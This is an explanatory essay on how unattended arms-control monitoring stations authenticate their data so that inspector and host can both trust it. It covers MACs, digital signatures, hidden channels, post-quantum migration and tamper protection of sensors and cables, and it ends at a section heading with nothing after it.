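# Monitoring data that the inspector can authenticate and the inspected state can read

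## What each side fears, and the tools for answering it

Some arms-control agreements depend on instruments that run unattended on another state's territory. The inspector, the foreign state or international body that relies on the data, wants proof that the data came from the instrument and that nobody changed them on the way. The host, the state where the instrument stands, wants proof that the instrument sends out only the agreed measurements. Authentication without secrecy protects data against forgery while letting every party read them. Simmons, in *A Natural Taxonomy for Digital Information Authentication Schemes*, dates the need for it to the early 1970s, when Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear-weapons laboratory, was working on seismic stations to check Soviet compliance with a proposed ban on all nuclear tests.

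### A seismometer in a Soviet borehole

Underground nuclear explosions shake the ground much as earthquakes do, and distant seismometers can detect the larger explosions. Small explosions and those muffled by a cavity are harder to detect. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Verification of Arms Control Treaties* (1989), detecting them requires stations 100 to 1,000 kilometres apart, which for the Soviet Union meant stations inside its borders.

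*CTB Negotiations*, a British government draft paper from the test-ban talks of the late 1970s, describes the monitoring stations the United States had in mind. Each would have a seismometer touching firm rock in a deep, narrow borehole, equipment to record its signals or transmit them continuously, and devices to guard against tampering. On 27 June 1978 the US delegation proposed fifteen such stations on Soviet territory. The Soviet side responded with a two-stage plan that would start with existing stations and introduce equipment for continuous, authenticated data later. Ringdal (1987) records that before the talks stopped in 1980, the parties had agreed to exchange data from high-quality stations inside their own territories.

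By 1958, Western experts had explained why they would not rely on stations that the other side ran. The accepted way to tell an explosion from an earthquake was then the direction of the first ground movement. An explosion pushes outward, so the ground first moves up at every distant station, while an earthquake makes it first move down at some of them. The experts objected that the host could switch a few wires at a station to reverse the recorded direction and pass off an explosion as an earthquake (Richards and Zavales, 1996, *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*).

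With digital data, the host can play the same trick by inserting one minus sign. It could also fabricate a record of quiet ground, replay last week's, or withhold a record while it decides what to do. *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* starts from the premise that the two parties distrust each other and that the designer should presume both are deceitful. Missing data are hard to interpret because equipment does sometimes break.

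The host fears espionage. In the 1950s Soviet negotiators argued, with some justification, that inspections without a prior treaty commitment would help US spies. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), in *The politics of verification*, notes that one agency can use monitoring data as evidence of compliance while another uses the same data to aim missiles. It gives the example of President Eisenhower's 1955 "Open Skies" proposal for mutual overflights, which would have eased fears of surprise attack and filled the gaps in US target lists. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, offered to accept any reasonable safeguard against spying by inspectors on their way to a site.

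A sealed American package in a borehole raises a narrower version of the same fear. Simmons points out that if the Soviet side could not read the package's output, the United States could have transmitted data the treaty did not allow, such as readings from a second instrument inside the package. The Soviet side therefore needed to be able to read the data, even though the United States also needed it protected against tampering.

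The inspector also has secrets to protect, because its hardware may contain advanced technology. In spring 1980, US officials were reviewing the prototype station for parts that might hand such technology to the Soviet Union, and they considered withdrawing an offer to lend one, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. The roles can also reverse. In 1987, a private US-Soviet project put a seismometer in the California desert to give Soviet scientists data on American tests, as a counterpart to stations in the Soviet Union, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gear Put in Desert to Supply Data to Soviets*. A state that expects to be both host and inspector has some reason to want a design that is fair to both.

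### Four tools and one record

Suppose the station sends one short record: station 7, record 413, second 30, first motion +18. Sandia's design authenticated data in one-second blocks, each far longer than this record. The calculations below use numbers small enough to work through by hand, which are too small to provide any security.

A *hash* is a short number that anyone can compute from a record by a public recipe. For example, the recipe might be to add the record's four numbers, divide by 33 and keep the remainder. The numbers add up to 468, so the hash is 6. If the host changes +18 to −18, the sum falls to 432 and the hash becomes 3, so anyone who has the old hash from a safe source can detect the change. Two records that share a hash are easy to find with this recipe, but finding them is infeasible with a secure hash function. Even a secure hash contains no secret, though, so a host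 that alters the record can compute the new hash and send it with the altered record.

A *message authentication code* (MAC) adds the secret. In this example, the station and the inspector share two numbers, 5 and 11, that the host does not know. The station multiplies the hash by 5, adds 11, and again keeps the remainder after dividing by 33. The result is 8 for the true record and would be 26 for the altered one. The host can read the record and see the 8, but cannot work out that the altered record needs 26.

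Simmons describes a version used in the US Federal Reserve's electronic funds transfers. The sender cuts the message into blocks of 64 bits, combines the first block with a secret starting value and encrypts the result under a secret key. The sender then combines that output with the second block, encrypts again, and repeats this through the last block. The final output is the MAC, and the message itself stays readable. An outsider who guesses the MAC has one chance in 2<sup>64</sup>, or about one in 18 billion billion, of being right.

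Anyone who can check a MAC can also make one, which is a serious problem between rival states. A host with the key can forge MACs, but without it the host cannot tell whether a MAC was computed honestly from the data or hides a few bits of other information. In 1972, Simmons and two colleagues eased this second problem by giving the host each key after its use.

*Encryption* turns a record into a form that only holders of the right key can read. For a single plus or minus sign, the key can be a coin toss that the station and the inspector share in secret beforehand. On heads the station sends the true sign, and on tails it sends the opposite. The host sees the sign that was sent but can't tell from it what the true sign is. (Simmons uses the example of an order to buy or sell a stock.) The host can still change a minus to a plus without knowing what either one means, and the inspector will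 then decode the opposite of the actual ground motion, the same result as the 1958 wiring trick.

Encryption can also protect against forgery. In a US military procedure that Simmons describes, the sender opens a sealed packet, adds the secret suffix inside it to the message, and encrypts the two together so that the suffix affects all of the encrypted text. The receiver accepts a message only if it decrypts to the matching suffix. The entire message must stay unreadable, since otherwise someone could move the suffix from a genuine message to a false one.

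A *digital signature* uses two keys instead of one. The signing device at the sensor holds a private key, and everyone else may have the matching public key. In the toy version, the private key is 7 and the public key is 3, both used with the number 33. To sign the record, the device raises its hash, 6, to the seventh power and divides by 33. The remainder, 30, is the signature. Anyone can check it by cubing 30 and dividing by 33, which leaves a remainder of 6, the hash of the true record. The altered record has hash 3, which doesn't match, so the check fails.

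To pass off the altered record, the host would need a number whose cube leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 33. With a number as small as 33, the host can find the answer, 9, by trial and error. Real keys of this type use numbers hundreds of digits long, which makes trial and error hopeless.

| Protection | Who can read the measurements | Who can make a false record that passes the check |
|---|---|---|
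| Hash alone | Anyone | Anyone |
| MAC | Anyone | Any holder of the shared secret key, including the inspector |
| Encryption alone | Holders of the decryption key | Holders of the encryption key; in simple schemes an outsider can also alter a record without reading it |
| Digital signature | Anyone | Only a holder of the private key |

Only the method in the last row suits the borehole, and it has two weaknesses. An inspector that kept a copy of the private key before installing the device can forge the device's signed records, which matters if the inspector wants to convince anyone else of a violation. Some signature methods also allow many valid signatures for the same record, so the choice of signature can carry a hidden message.

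None of the four tools stops a replay by itself, because yesterday's record still passes the check today with its original signature. To expose replays, each signed message in the design Simmons describes includes the station's identity, the date, the clock time and a message number along with the measurement. An old record then arrives with an old number, and a lost one leaves a gap in the count. The gap proves that something is missing, but the cause could still be a cut cable or a broken antenna.

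### Authentic data and authentic equipment

If the host swaps the wires between the seismometer and the signing device, as in the earlier example, the device receives −18 instead of 18. It then produces a valid signature for a false record.

Arms-control writers use "authentication" for the defence against both kinds of cheating, which causes confusion. Tolk (2015), in *Authentication in Arms Control*, separates the two senses. Equipment authentication gives the inspector confidence that the hardware and software report accurately on what they monitor. Data authentication gives the inspector confidence that the data came from the specified equipment, within the specified time, and that nobody altered them afterwards. Kouzes and Fuller (2001), in *Authentication of Monitoring Systems for Non-Proliferation and Arms Control*, trace the confusion to a difference between institutions. US usage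 applies the word to equipment, while the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear facilities to check that states do not divert material to weapons, has typically applied it to data.

Equipment authentication is by far the more laborious job. Kennedy's letter already included a simple form of it, in which visiting observers would bring portable seismometers and set them on the station's own pedestals. Such comparisons catch a broken or badly wired instrument, but not what Tolk (2007), in *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers*, calls a hidden switch, a feature that makes the device behave correctly during tests and give altered results in use. Finding one requires inspecting circuits and source code.

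*Certification* is the host's assurance that a device and its output disclose nothing beyond what the parties agreed. Besides reading the output, the host has other checks to make, and Tolk's list includes radio emissions, sound, and signals on cables. Timing can also leak information. In Tolk's example, a radiation detector that finishes its count quickly reveals that the source is strong, whatever the display shows.

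The two sides' checks conflict. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012) note in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* that each party typically wants to be the last to have access to the device, which is impossible for both. They propose that the host certify several identical copies, after which the inspector picks one at random for use and takes another home to examine. This assures the host that it approved whichever copy is running, and the inspector that a host which doctored one copy risked having it chosen for dismantling.

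Who builds the equipment also affects which side has the harder job of checking it. MacArthur and colleagues describe most IAEA inspections as inspector-driven, meaning that the inspector designs and builds the equipment and the host then gets a chance to certify it. The borehole station is inspector-driven too. With nuclear warheads, the host usually supplies the equipment, and the inspector has the hard work of authenticating it.

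### Encrypted, readable, or reduced to yes or no

The same measurements can leave the site in three forms, and each form costs somebody something.

The station can encrypt all its data so that the host cannot read it. The inspector then receives the full data privately, and can also detect forgery if the station adds a MAC or a signature. But the host can no longer certify the output. It may have examined the device before installation, but once the stream starts it has to take the contents on trust. That was too much to ask of the Soviet Union in a treaty with the United States. It may be tolerable where the host trusts the inspecting body more, or worries mainly about outsiders listening in. Nuclear safeguards are the most likely setting, though a second inspector can complicate the arrangement there. Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, runs its own inspections of civil nuclear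 material in the European Union, often with instruments it shares with the IAEA.

The station can instead sign the data and leave them readable. This still protects against forgery and lets the host check the contents, but the inspector gives up its privacy. A host that sees every record, perhaps before the inspector does, can tell at once which one incriminates it and cut the line, though that would leave a conspicuous gap. The host must also be willing to let the inspector have the measurements themselves. For ground motion that is a modest concession, and readable data suit the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which opened for signature in 1996, would ban all nuclear explosions, and relies on a worldwide network of monitoring stations. A Sandia paper of the same year, *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, recommended authenticating the data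 at all critical stations. The same arrangement appears in planning for warhead inspections. Benz, Tolk and Tanner (2014) describe a "Red Box" that confirms the data came from authentic equipment, signs them and passes them to the host, which reviews them before forwarding them to the inspector.

Some measurements are too sensitive for that. A detailed radiation reading from a warhead component could reveal its design, so the equipment sits behind an information barrier, a set of technical and procedural controls that releases only an agreed result. The result might be a single "yes", meaning that the quantity of plutonium is above a threshold. MacArthur and colleagues point out that a barrier that protects the host's information well also withholds from the inspector anything that could confirm the host's declaration. The inspector cannot reanalyse a "yes" or compare it with its own records,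 and a signature on it shows only that this particular device produced it. The inspector's confidence then depends almost entirely on authenticating the equipment, which is why Kouzes and Fuller would sometimes choose an older, simpler processor over a faster one with many unneeded features.

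## Signing data that the host can read but cannot forge

### A key handed over after use

Public-key cryptography, on which digital signatures depend, entered the open literature in 1976. In 1972, when Sandia was designing a station to share with the Soviet Union, the available ciphers all used one secret key at both ends. Simmons and two colleagues, Stewart and Stokes, found a compromise that works with such a cipher:

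1. The station records a block of ground motion and leaves it readable.
2. It condenses the whole block into a short value by chained encryption, much as in the Federal Reserve's MAC.
3. It encrypts that short value and attaches the result, the authenticator, to the readable block.
4. The inspector, who holds the same secret key, repeats the calculation and accepts the block if the two authenticators match.
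5. The inspector then gives the key to the host, which runs the same calculation on its own copy of the transmission.

The host can now make authenticators with that key, but it gains nothing because the inspector already has the block and the station has switched to another key.

Each side's confidence rests on the difficulty of finding a key that links a given block to a given authenticator, which is infeasible if the cipher is good. The station computes the authenticator A from the block M and the key K, so that A = f(K, M). To send a false block, the host must find K while the station is still using it, and it has only M and A to work from. To send out a hidden message, the inspector would have the station replace A with a value A* that carries the message, and would later have to give the host a key K* for which f(K*, M) = A*.

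The toy code from the previous section shows what happens when the problem is easy. The record's hash was 6, the secret numbers were 5 and 11, and the authenticator was 8. Suppose the package sends 20 instead, as a code word. The inspector can later tell the host that the secret numbers were 5 and 23. The host computes 5 × 6 + 23 = 53, divides by 33, gets a remainder of 20 and finds nothing wrong.

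The two problems differ in that the host knows a key linking M and A exists, whereas the inspector may be looking for one that doesn't. The Data Encryption Standard (DES), the US cipher that Simmons uses in several examples, has 2<sup>56</sup> keys, and a 64-bit authenticator has 2<sup>64</sup> possible values, so the chance that at least one key produces a given A* is about one in 256. With unlimited computing power, the host could forge, but the inspector would usually still fail.

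The argument also assumes that the station cannot choose its key after seeing the data. If it could, it would need to try only about a thousand keys to find one whose authenticator starts with ten chosen bits. To prevent this, the parties would have to fix the order of the keys beforehand, in a way that the host can verify.

### The wait for the key

Until the key arrives, the host can read every measurement but has to trust the authenticator without being able to check it. Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, explains that no single-key system can avoid this, because a host that had the key before transmission could forge authenticators as well as check them. The inspector therefore has to withhold the key until it has received the block.

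*The Use of Public Key Cryptography in Communication System Design* (Adleman and Rivest, 1978) describes a variant in which the station encrypted everything and the United States surrendered each month's key at the end of the month. The people involved apparently found a month too long to wait, but thought that exchanging keys more often would make handling them unacceptably risky. Simmons's solution was to have the cipher generate a long series of keys. The station and the inspector can do this, for example, by encrypting the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on under a master key that the host never receives. The inspector can then release a key for every block without sending couriers to the station.

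A signal takes about a quarter of a second to travel up to a geostationary satellite and back down. Sending the block to the inspector and then the key to the host therefore takes about half a second, ignoring computing time. With one-second blocks, the host can check the first measurement in a block about 1.5 seconds after it is taken. The table assumes a 64-bit authenticator for each block.

| Block length and key release | Longest wait for a measurement's check | Unchecked authenticator bits at any moment |
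|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds, key by satellite | 60.5 seconds | up to 64 |
| 1 second, key by satellite | 1.5 seconds | up to 64 |
| 0.1 second, key by satellite | 0.6 seconds | about 320 |
| 1 second, keys released after 30 days | 30 days | about 166 million |

With monthly release, about 21 megabytes could leave the country before the host could detect anything wrong. With release by satellite, only 64 bits, or eight characters of text, get out if the host checks every block and cuts the line at the first mismatch. Blocks shorter than the satellite delay shorten the wait but leave more authenticators unchecked at once. The wait can't fall below half a second, so the scheme comes close to authentication without secrecy but can't fully achieve it.

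A shorter authenticator leaves less room for a hidden message but is easier to guess. *TRACE* (Skogmo, 1989) describes a tamper-resistant camera enclosure that sends its pictures unencrypted with a 10-bit authentication value. A forger has a 1 in 1,024 chance of guessing that value. This may be enough when a wrong guess raises an alarm, but it is weak protection for a treaty in which one forged record could conceal a nuclear test.

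### The private key goes into the borehole

Public-key cryptography removes the wait. In the version Simmons describes, the United States installs a private key next to the seismometer, in a package that erases the key if anyone tampers with it. It gives the matching public key to the Soviet side, and perhaps to third parties. The host can then read the station's data but cannot forge it, which Adleman and Rivest compare to being able to read a language but not write it.

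Rivest, Shamir and Adleman's own system, RSA, is one way to do this. The designer picks two large prime numbers, p and q, and multiplies them to get n. The designer then picks two exponents, d and e, whose product leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (p − 1)(q − 1). The pair (d, n) is the private key and the pair (e, n) is the public key. Let R be the complete record, H(R) its hash and σ its signature, and let "mod n" mean the remainder after division by n:

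- Signing: σ = H(R)<sup>d</sup> mod n
- Verification: accept R if σ<sup>e</sup> mod n = H(R)

Verification works because raising a number to the power d and then to the power e returns the original number, modulo n. In the earlier example, n was 33, which is 3 × 11, so (p − 1)(q − 1) is 2 × 10 = 20. The private exponent 7 and the public exponent 3 work together because their product, 21, leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 20. Anyone who can factor 33 into 3 and 11 can work out the private exponent from the public one. RSA is safe only as long as nobody can factor an n that is hundreds of digits long.

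In Simmons's own version, the device transforms the entire record with the private key instead of adding a separate signature. Anyone with the public key can reverse the transformation and read the record. The inspector recognises a genuine record by its expected contents, such as the right station number and date. An example in his 1985 paper uses a 48-bit message followed by 16 zeros, so a number chosen at random has one chance in 65,536 of producing the right ending when the transformation is reversed.

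Sixteen zeros would be too few in practice. A host with the public key can privately try numbers until one produces the zeros, which takes a computer moments. The forged record would contain a random measurement that wouldn't look much like quiet ground, but a sound design shouldn't allow even that. Longer expected contents make forgery harder, and so does the hash in the formulas above. The host can still pick a σ at random and compute σ<sup>e</sup> mod n, but it would then have to find a record with exactly that hash.

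If the host has the public key before the first record arrives, it never has to trust the inspector, because it can hold each record briefly, check it and then release it. With some signature schemes, a message could still be hidden in the choice of signature.

### What a record has to contain

A valid signature shows that the device signed this record at some time. Adleman and Rivest name two attacks that the signature alone doesn't stop: inserting and deleting transmissions so that the inspector sees calm ground during a test. The identifiers in Simmons's records address these attacks, and each serves a different purpose.

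| Field | What the host might try | Why the other fields would miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Station number | Passing off records from a quiet station as records from the one near the test | Two stations can have the same clock time and the same message number |
| Date and time | Holding back the entire stream while deciding what to do | A delayed stream still has an unbroken count |
| Message number | Removing a record, or sending one twice | If a station transmits only when the ground moves, a gap in time looks normal |

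A single signature has to cover the measurement and all the fields together. If the device signed them separately, the host could attach today's date to last week's ground motion and both signatures would pass. If a station has its own key pair, the key that verifies its records already identifies it, but including the station number adds almost no overhead and guards against mix-ups in the list of keys.

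The inspector also has to check the fields. It should compare the signed time with the arrival time and question any record that arrives later than the satellite link's delay and clock error can explain. The clock should be inside the protected package, because a host that could set it could give records any date.

Message numbers need enough digits to avoid repeating. At one record a second, a 16-bit counter returns to zero after about 18 hours and starts reusing numbers, while a 32-bit counter lasts 136 years. The counter must also keep its value through a power failure, or the host could reset it by cutting the power.

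The inspector cannot tell from numbering alone that the latest record is missing, because the gap appears only when a later record arrives. If the host cuts the line after record 413, the inspector notices only because record 414 is overdue. When a station sends a signed record every second, even if nothing is happening, the inspector can notice an interruption almost at once. When a station transmits only after a tremor, the inspector cannot tell a quiet day from a cut cable unless the station also sends regular signed messages to report that it is working.

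### Whose algorithm, and whose constants

Simmons points out that the design works with any public-key algorithm that separates signing from verifying. The host and the inspector still have to agree on one, and each faces a different risk. If the host secretly knows how to break the algorithm, it can send the inspector false records. If the inspector knows how, the harm to the host is smaller than it seems, because an inspector that installed the private key could have kept a copy and forged records anyway. The inspector therefore has the stronger claim to choose the algorithm in a purely bilateral arrangement. This no longer holds when outsiders will judge disputed records, because everyone involved then needs confidence that nobody can forge them.

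American designs relied on American cryptography. *Public-key data authentication for treaty verification* (1992) describes a Sandia module for treaty monitoring built on the Digital Signature Standard of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Hart and Rembold's *Evaluation of the Geotech SMART24BH 20Vpp/5Vpp data acquisition system* reports tests of borehole equipment that signed its data with a Fortezza card, a plug-in device developed by the US National Security Agency (NSA). Because the NSA both designs American ciphers and breaks foreign ones, a foreign host could reasonably ask whether it had built in a backdoor.

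The constants in a signature scheme often attract suspicion. Elliptic-curve signatures, a more compact alternative to RSA, use arithmetic on the points of a curve such as y² = x³ + ax + b, and someone has to choose a and b. For the widely used US curves, the NSA supplied "seed" numbers, and a public recipe turned each seed into a curve. This prevented the NSA from choosing a curve directly, but if it knew of a rare weak type of curve, it could have tried seeds until one produced a curve of that type. The NSA never explained where its seeds came from.

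States choosing new constants can avoid the problem by generating the seed together. Each side picks a random number and sends the other only its hash. Once both have received the hashes, they reveal their numbers and hash the two together to produce the seed. Neither side can steer the outcome, because each committed to its number before seeing the other's.

They can also use two algorithms. In a later version of his design, meant for disputes before third parties, Simmons has each participant add signing equipment that it built itself, and notes that they need not use the same algorithm or key size. If the inspector accepts only records that pass every check, a forger has to break all of the algorithms, so exploiting a hidden weakness in the American one would not be enough to forge a record that also needs a sound Russian signature.

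### When an algorithm weakens after installation

A monitoring station may have to run for decades on the algorithm it was built with, and that algorithm's security margin can shrink over time, as RSA's has. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic 2026) reports that a researcher at Anthropic, a US AI company, used its Claude model and idle graphics processors to factor RSA-896, an 896-bit challenge number, in September 2026. The work took ten days on many processors, or about 30 years of processor time in total, according to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele 2026). A state that wanted to falsify the record of a nuclear test could use far more computing power.

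Keys of 1,024 bits are the next common size up. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with cryptographers, found ways to forge signatures made with such keys, and to factor the keys, with less work than before. Keys of 2,048 bits and more remain secure. *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* (Antipov, 2026) puts the number of requests needed for one forgery at four billion. A station that signs one record a second would take about 127 years to produce that many signatures, so this kind of attack is poorly suited to a seismometer. Factoring is the greater danger because it needs only the public key, which this design gives to the host.

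Some authentication codes need no unproven assumption about what is hard to compute. Simmons cites a bound showing that if such a code has N possible keys, a forger's best chance of success is at least 1/√N. To keep that chance down to one in 2<sup>64</sup>, the station and the inspector need at least 2<sup>128</sup> possible keys, or 128 secret bits for each record if they never reuse any. Over ten years at one record a second, that comes to about 5 gigabytes. Simmons considered the amount of secret key needed a serious drawback in 1987, but a memory card can now hold that much.

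These codes protect the inspector against a host with unlimited computing power, but they give the host no assurance that an authenticator doesn't contain a hidden message. As with the toy code, many keys fit any given record and authenticator, so an inspector who had hidden a message could always produce a key afterwards that made the authenticator look legitimate.

If the signature algorithm breaks, the seismic records lose value as evidence. They were readable all along, so the break exposes no secrets, whereas an eavesdropper who has stored encrypted messages can read them once the cipher fails. The inspector still has good reason to believe the records in its own archive, because it knows when they arrived. But an outsider can't tell a signed record dated 2015 from one forged last week.

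Before the signature algorithm fails, the parties can protect old records by computing a hash of the whole archive and signing it with a newer algorithm. They leave copies with the host, the inspector and others. Anyone who later produces a forged record dated 2015 has to explain why it isn't in the archive. This works only if nobody could forge the records at the time of the deposit, and the parties may not know when forgery has become possible.

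On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased AI models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The joint statement, published by Anthropic (2026), says that the flaws are in the mathematics and have always existed. If a treaty relied on an affected algorithm, someone who had found the flaw earlier could have forged the treaty's records from the first day.

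The announcement also shows how unevenly such knowledge can spread. The companies told the US government promptly, consulted it on what to disclose, named no algorithms and withheld their methods. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that these findings prompted an NSA warning a few days earlier. The companies say there is no immediate threat to the public. But a state that shares monitoring equipment with the United States cannot tell from the statement whether its own algorithm is affected, while the United States may know.

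Conversely, a host could falsely claim to have broken the signature scheme in order to disown an incriminating record. A real break is easy to demonstrate if the attack runs in a reasonable time. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a cryptography blog post, points out that an attacker can hand over the code and let anyone confirm that it recovers keys and signs messages. The parties could also generate a fresh key pair, destroy the private key and ask the host to sign a message of the inspector's choice. A valid signature would confirm the break, but failure would be less conclusive, since a state that can forge signatures may prefer to hide it.

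### Moving to post-quantum signatures

A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could factor large numbers and break elliptic-curve signatures. Post-quantum signatures rely on other mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently, even with such a computer. Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026) says that the newly found weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027. In the statement, eight technology companies, including Google and Microsoft, endorsed the US government's call for others to move as soon as possible.

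The first difficulty for a monitoring station is the size of the signatures. A seismometer that measures motion in three directions, 40 times a second, at 3 bytes a reading, produces 360 bytes of data a second. If the station signs its data every second, a typical elliptic-curve signature adds 64 bytes each time. The smallest signature in ML-DSA, NIST's main post-quantum signature standard, adds 2,420 bytes, nearly seven times as much as the data it protects. Signing every ten seconds reduces the ML-DSA signature data to 242 bytes a second and delays the inspector's alarm by a few seconds at most.

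NIST has also standardised SLH-DSA, which relies only on the security of hash functions. Its smallest signatures are 7,856 bytes, or about 131 bytes a second for a station that signs once a minute. Signing already depends on a secure hash, so SLH-DSA adds little mathematical risk, which is an advantage for buried equipment that is hard to reach.

The new public key then has to reach the inspector without the host substituting its own. In 1999, *Data Authentication Demonstration for Radionuclide Stations* described a remote command that made a station replace its key pair and send back the new public key. The device can protect that message by signing it with the old private key, as long as the host cannot forge the old signatures. A host that can forge them could announce a key of its own and sign data as the station from then on. Migration is therefore much easier before the old algorithm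 is broken than afterward, when the inspector would have to visit each site to collect the new key in person. Older devices may need a visit anyway, because they lack the memory or computing power for the new algorithm, and the host would then have to certify the replacement device.

Signature schemes based on new mathematics may have flaws that expert review has missed. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a candidate for a further NIST post-quantum signature standard that had withstood two years of expert review. In about 60 hours, a Claude model found a mathematical symmetry that halves the scheme's effective key size. For the smallest version, the expected number of steps needed to recover a private key fell from 2<sup>64</sup> to 2<sup>38</sup>, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to attack,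 but HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme from the NIST process, according to Birch's *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (2026).

An earlier attack broke SIKE, another candidate in NIST's post-quantum programme, in an hour on a laptop. The mathematician J. M. Pollard broke one of the two signature schemes discussed in Simmons's 1985 paper within a week of the talk, so Simmons had to add a postscript.

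A station that has to last for decades is better off with two signatures on each record during the changeover, one from an established algorithm and one from a post-quantum standard. As long as the inspector requires both to be valid, the record is still protected if one algorithm is unexpectedly broken. Adding a 64-byte elliptic-curve signature to a 2,420-byte ML-DSA signature increases the total size by less than 3 per cent.

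## Protecting the sensor and its signing key

Even if both algorithms remain unbroken, they protect a record only from the moment the device signs it. If the device receives false data, it still produces a valid signature, as with the swapped seismometer wires.

A flaw in a consumer camera had the same effect. Nikon's Z6 III could sign its pictures under C2PA, an industry standard for recording where an image came from. In September 2025 Adam Horshack, a member of an online photography forum, copied an image file from another camera onto the Nikon's memory card and used the Nikon's multiple-exposure function to merge it with a black frame. The camera signed the result as authentic, although nobody had broken its cryptography, according to heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication*. Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates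 after major vulnerability exposed* reports that the trick also worked on an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a jet, and that Nikon revoked all its certificates.

*How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* assumes a sound instrument and deals only with manipulation of the data afterwards. Baldwin (2016), in *Final Report for FY15 Spent Fuel Project Task 12*, considers the instrument itself, one that would measure spent nuclear fuel before disposal with no inspector present, and warns that signed data can be correct to the last bit and still "utterly untrue".

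### From the ground to the signed record

A host can cheat without touching the equipment. Some of the instruments Baldwin considers expose the fuel to neutrons from a piece of californium and measure the response. If the operator swaps the californium for a stronger or weaker piece, the detectors still work correctly but the result is wrong. The operator could also insert the fuel only partway, which an inspector in the room would probably notice. Baldwin proposes listing every assumption behind the measurement and checking each one independently, for example with a position sensor that signs its own messages. It also helps if the inspector can order the instrument to produce a known test signal. A seismometer can do this with a coil that nudges its moving mass, and a host feeding in an old recording would have to fake the response.

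The next weak point is the cable from the sensor to the electronics that digitise and sign its signal. Only digital data can be signed, so the raw signal on this cable has no cryptographic protection. The host could tap the cable, record an hour of the signal while the ground is quiet, and play it back during a nuclear test.

One defence is a tamper-indicating conduit, a pipe around the cable that shows any damage. *The Impact of Safeguards Authentication Measures on the Facility Operator* (Tolk, Merkle and Aparo, 2008) describes a plant that was built without it. Several hundred metres of conduit, with sealed junction boxes along the way, had to be added later, at a much higher cost than during construction. Digitising the signal closer to the sensor would have avoided much of this work, because data can travel over unprotected cables once a device has signed them. In at least one installation,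 signed data cross the host country's own network and are stored on its computers.

Existing nuclear plants often have 100 metres or more of cable between the sensor and the inspectors' cabinet. In *Active Time-Domain Reflectometry for Unattended Safeguards Systems*, Tedeschi, Smith and colleagues (2015) write that conduit is impractical over such distances because inspectors would have to examine all of it, including stretches that are hard to reach. They tested equipment that checks the cable by sending a signal down it. Part of the signal bounces back wherever the cable's impedance (its resistance to a changing signal) differs, such as at a tap, and the delay gives the location. In a common type of cable the signal travels at about two-thirds of the speed of light, so a tap 25 metres away returns an echo after about 250 nanoseconds.

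The strength of the echo depends on the cable's normal impedance, Z<sub>0</sub>, and the impedance Z that the signal meets at the tap:

ρ = (Z − Z<sub>0</sub>) / (Z + Z<sub>0</sub>)

Suppose the host connects a playback device with an impedance of 50 ohms across a 50-ohm cable. Their combined impedance is 25 ohms, so ρ is −25/75, and a third of the signal's amplitude is reflected. An ideal recorder with an impedance of 10 million ohms lowers the impedance by only 0.00025 ohms and reflects 2.5 millionths of the amplitude, far too little to notice. Real recorders disturb the cable somewhat more.

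In *Passive Noise Analysis for Advanced Tamper Indication*, Baker, Sanders and colleagues (2015) monitored the noise already on the cable instead. Their software splits the noise into frequency bands and flags any band whose energy leaves its normal range. In the laboratory it could detect disconnection, recording and playback, and swapped hardware. It detected high-impedance devices like the recorder mainly because they changed how much radio interference the cable picked up, which is an unreliable effect. Results in an industrial facility were mixed, and Baker and colleagues recommend combining the two methods. Both compare the cable with an earlier baseline, so neither would reveal a tap that was already there when the inspector recorded the baseline.

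The signing device needs a case that shows any breach. The usual kind is passive, with a surface that is hard to repair invisibly, and it works only if inspectors examine every side of it in person. Under Baldwin's rule, inspectors who find damage must distrust everything the instrument has sent since the last good inspection, even if the signatures are valid, because the host may have copied the private key. With yearly inspections, they could lose a year of data. Records that incriminate the host would keep most of their value, though, since the host had no reason to forge them.

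Active protection responds to tampering at once. Card readers and cash machines often have a mesh of fine circuits in their cases and erase their secrets if someone drills through it, as Hackaday's *Tamper Detection With Time-Domain Reflectometry* (2026) explains. Another approach fills the case with radio waves and monitors changes in how they travel, but *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025) notes that noise and deliberate signal manipulation can defeat it. Monitoring equipment commonly keeps the private key in memory that loses its contents without power, so that an alarm can erase it immediately. A host that attacks the case can therefore stop a station from sending authenticated data, but cannot then use the station's key to sign data itself.

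Tolk and colleagues argue that with enough layers of active detection, inspectors may need to examine the case only after an anomaly. Baldwin is more sceptical, because most active systems detect only some kinds of attack, and an intruder may be able to bypass a switch on the lid. Baldwin's caution seems right for a treaty, where the attacker is a state that can practise on its own copy of the device.

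Every connection through the case gives an attacker another way in, as the Nikon's memory card did. The host could interrupt the power to disturb a measurement, or send false commands or a false time. The designer can minimise connections and have the device check a signature on every incoming message. The equipment also needs protection before use, and Tolk and colleagues want it kept in a tamper-indicating enclosure during shipment and storage whenever unauthorised people might reach it.

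### Four generations of Sandia item monitors

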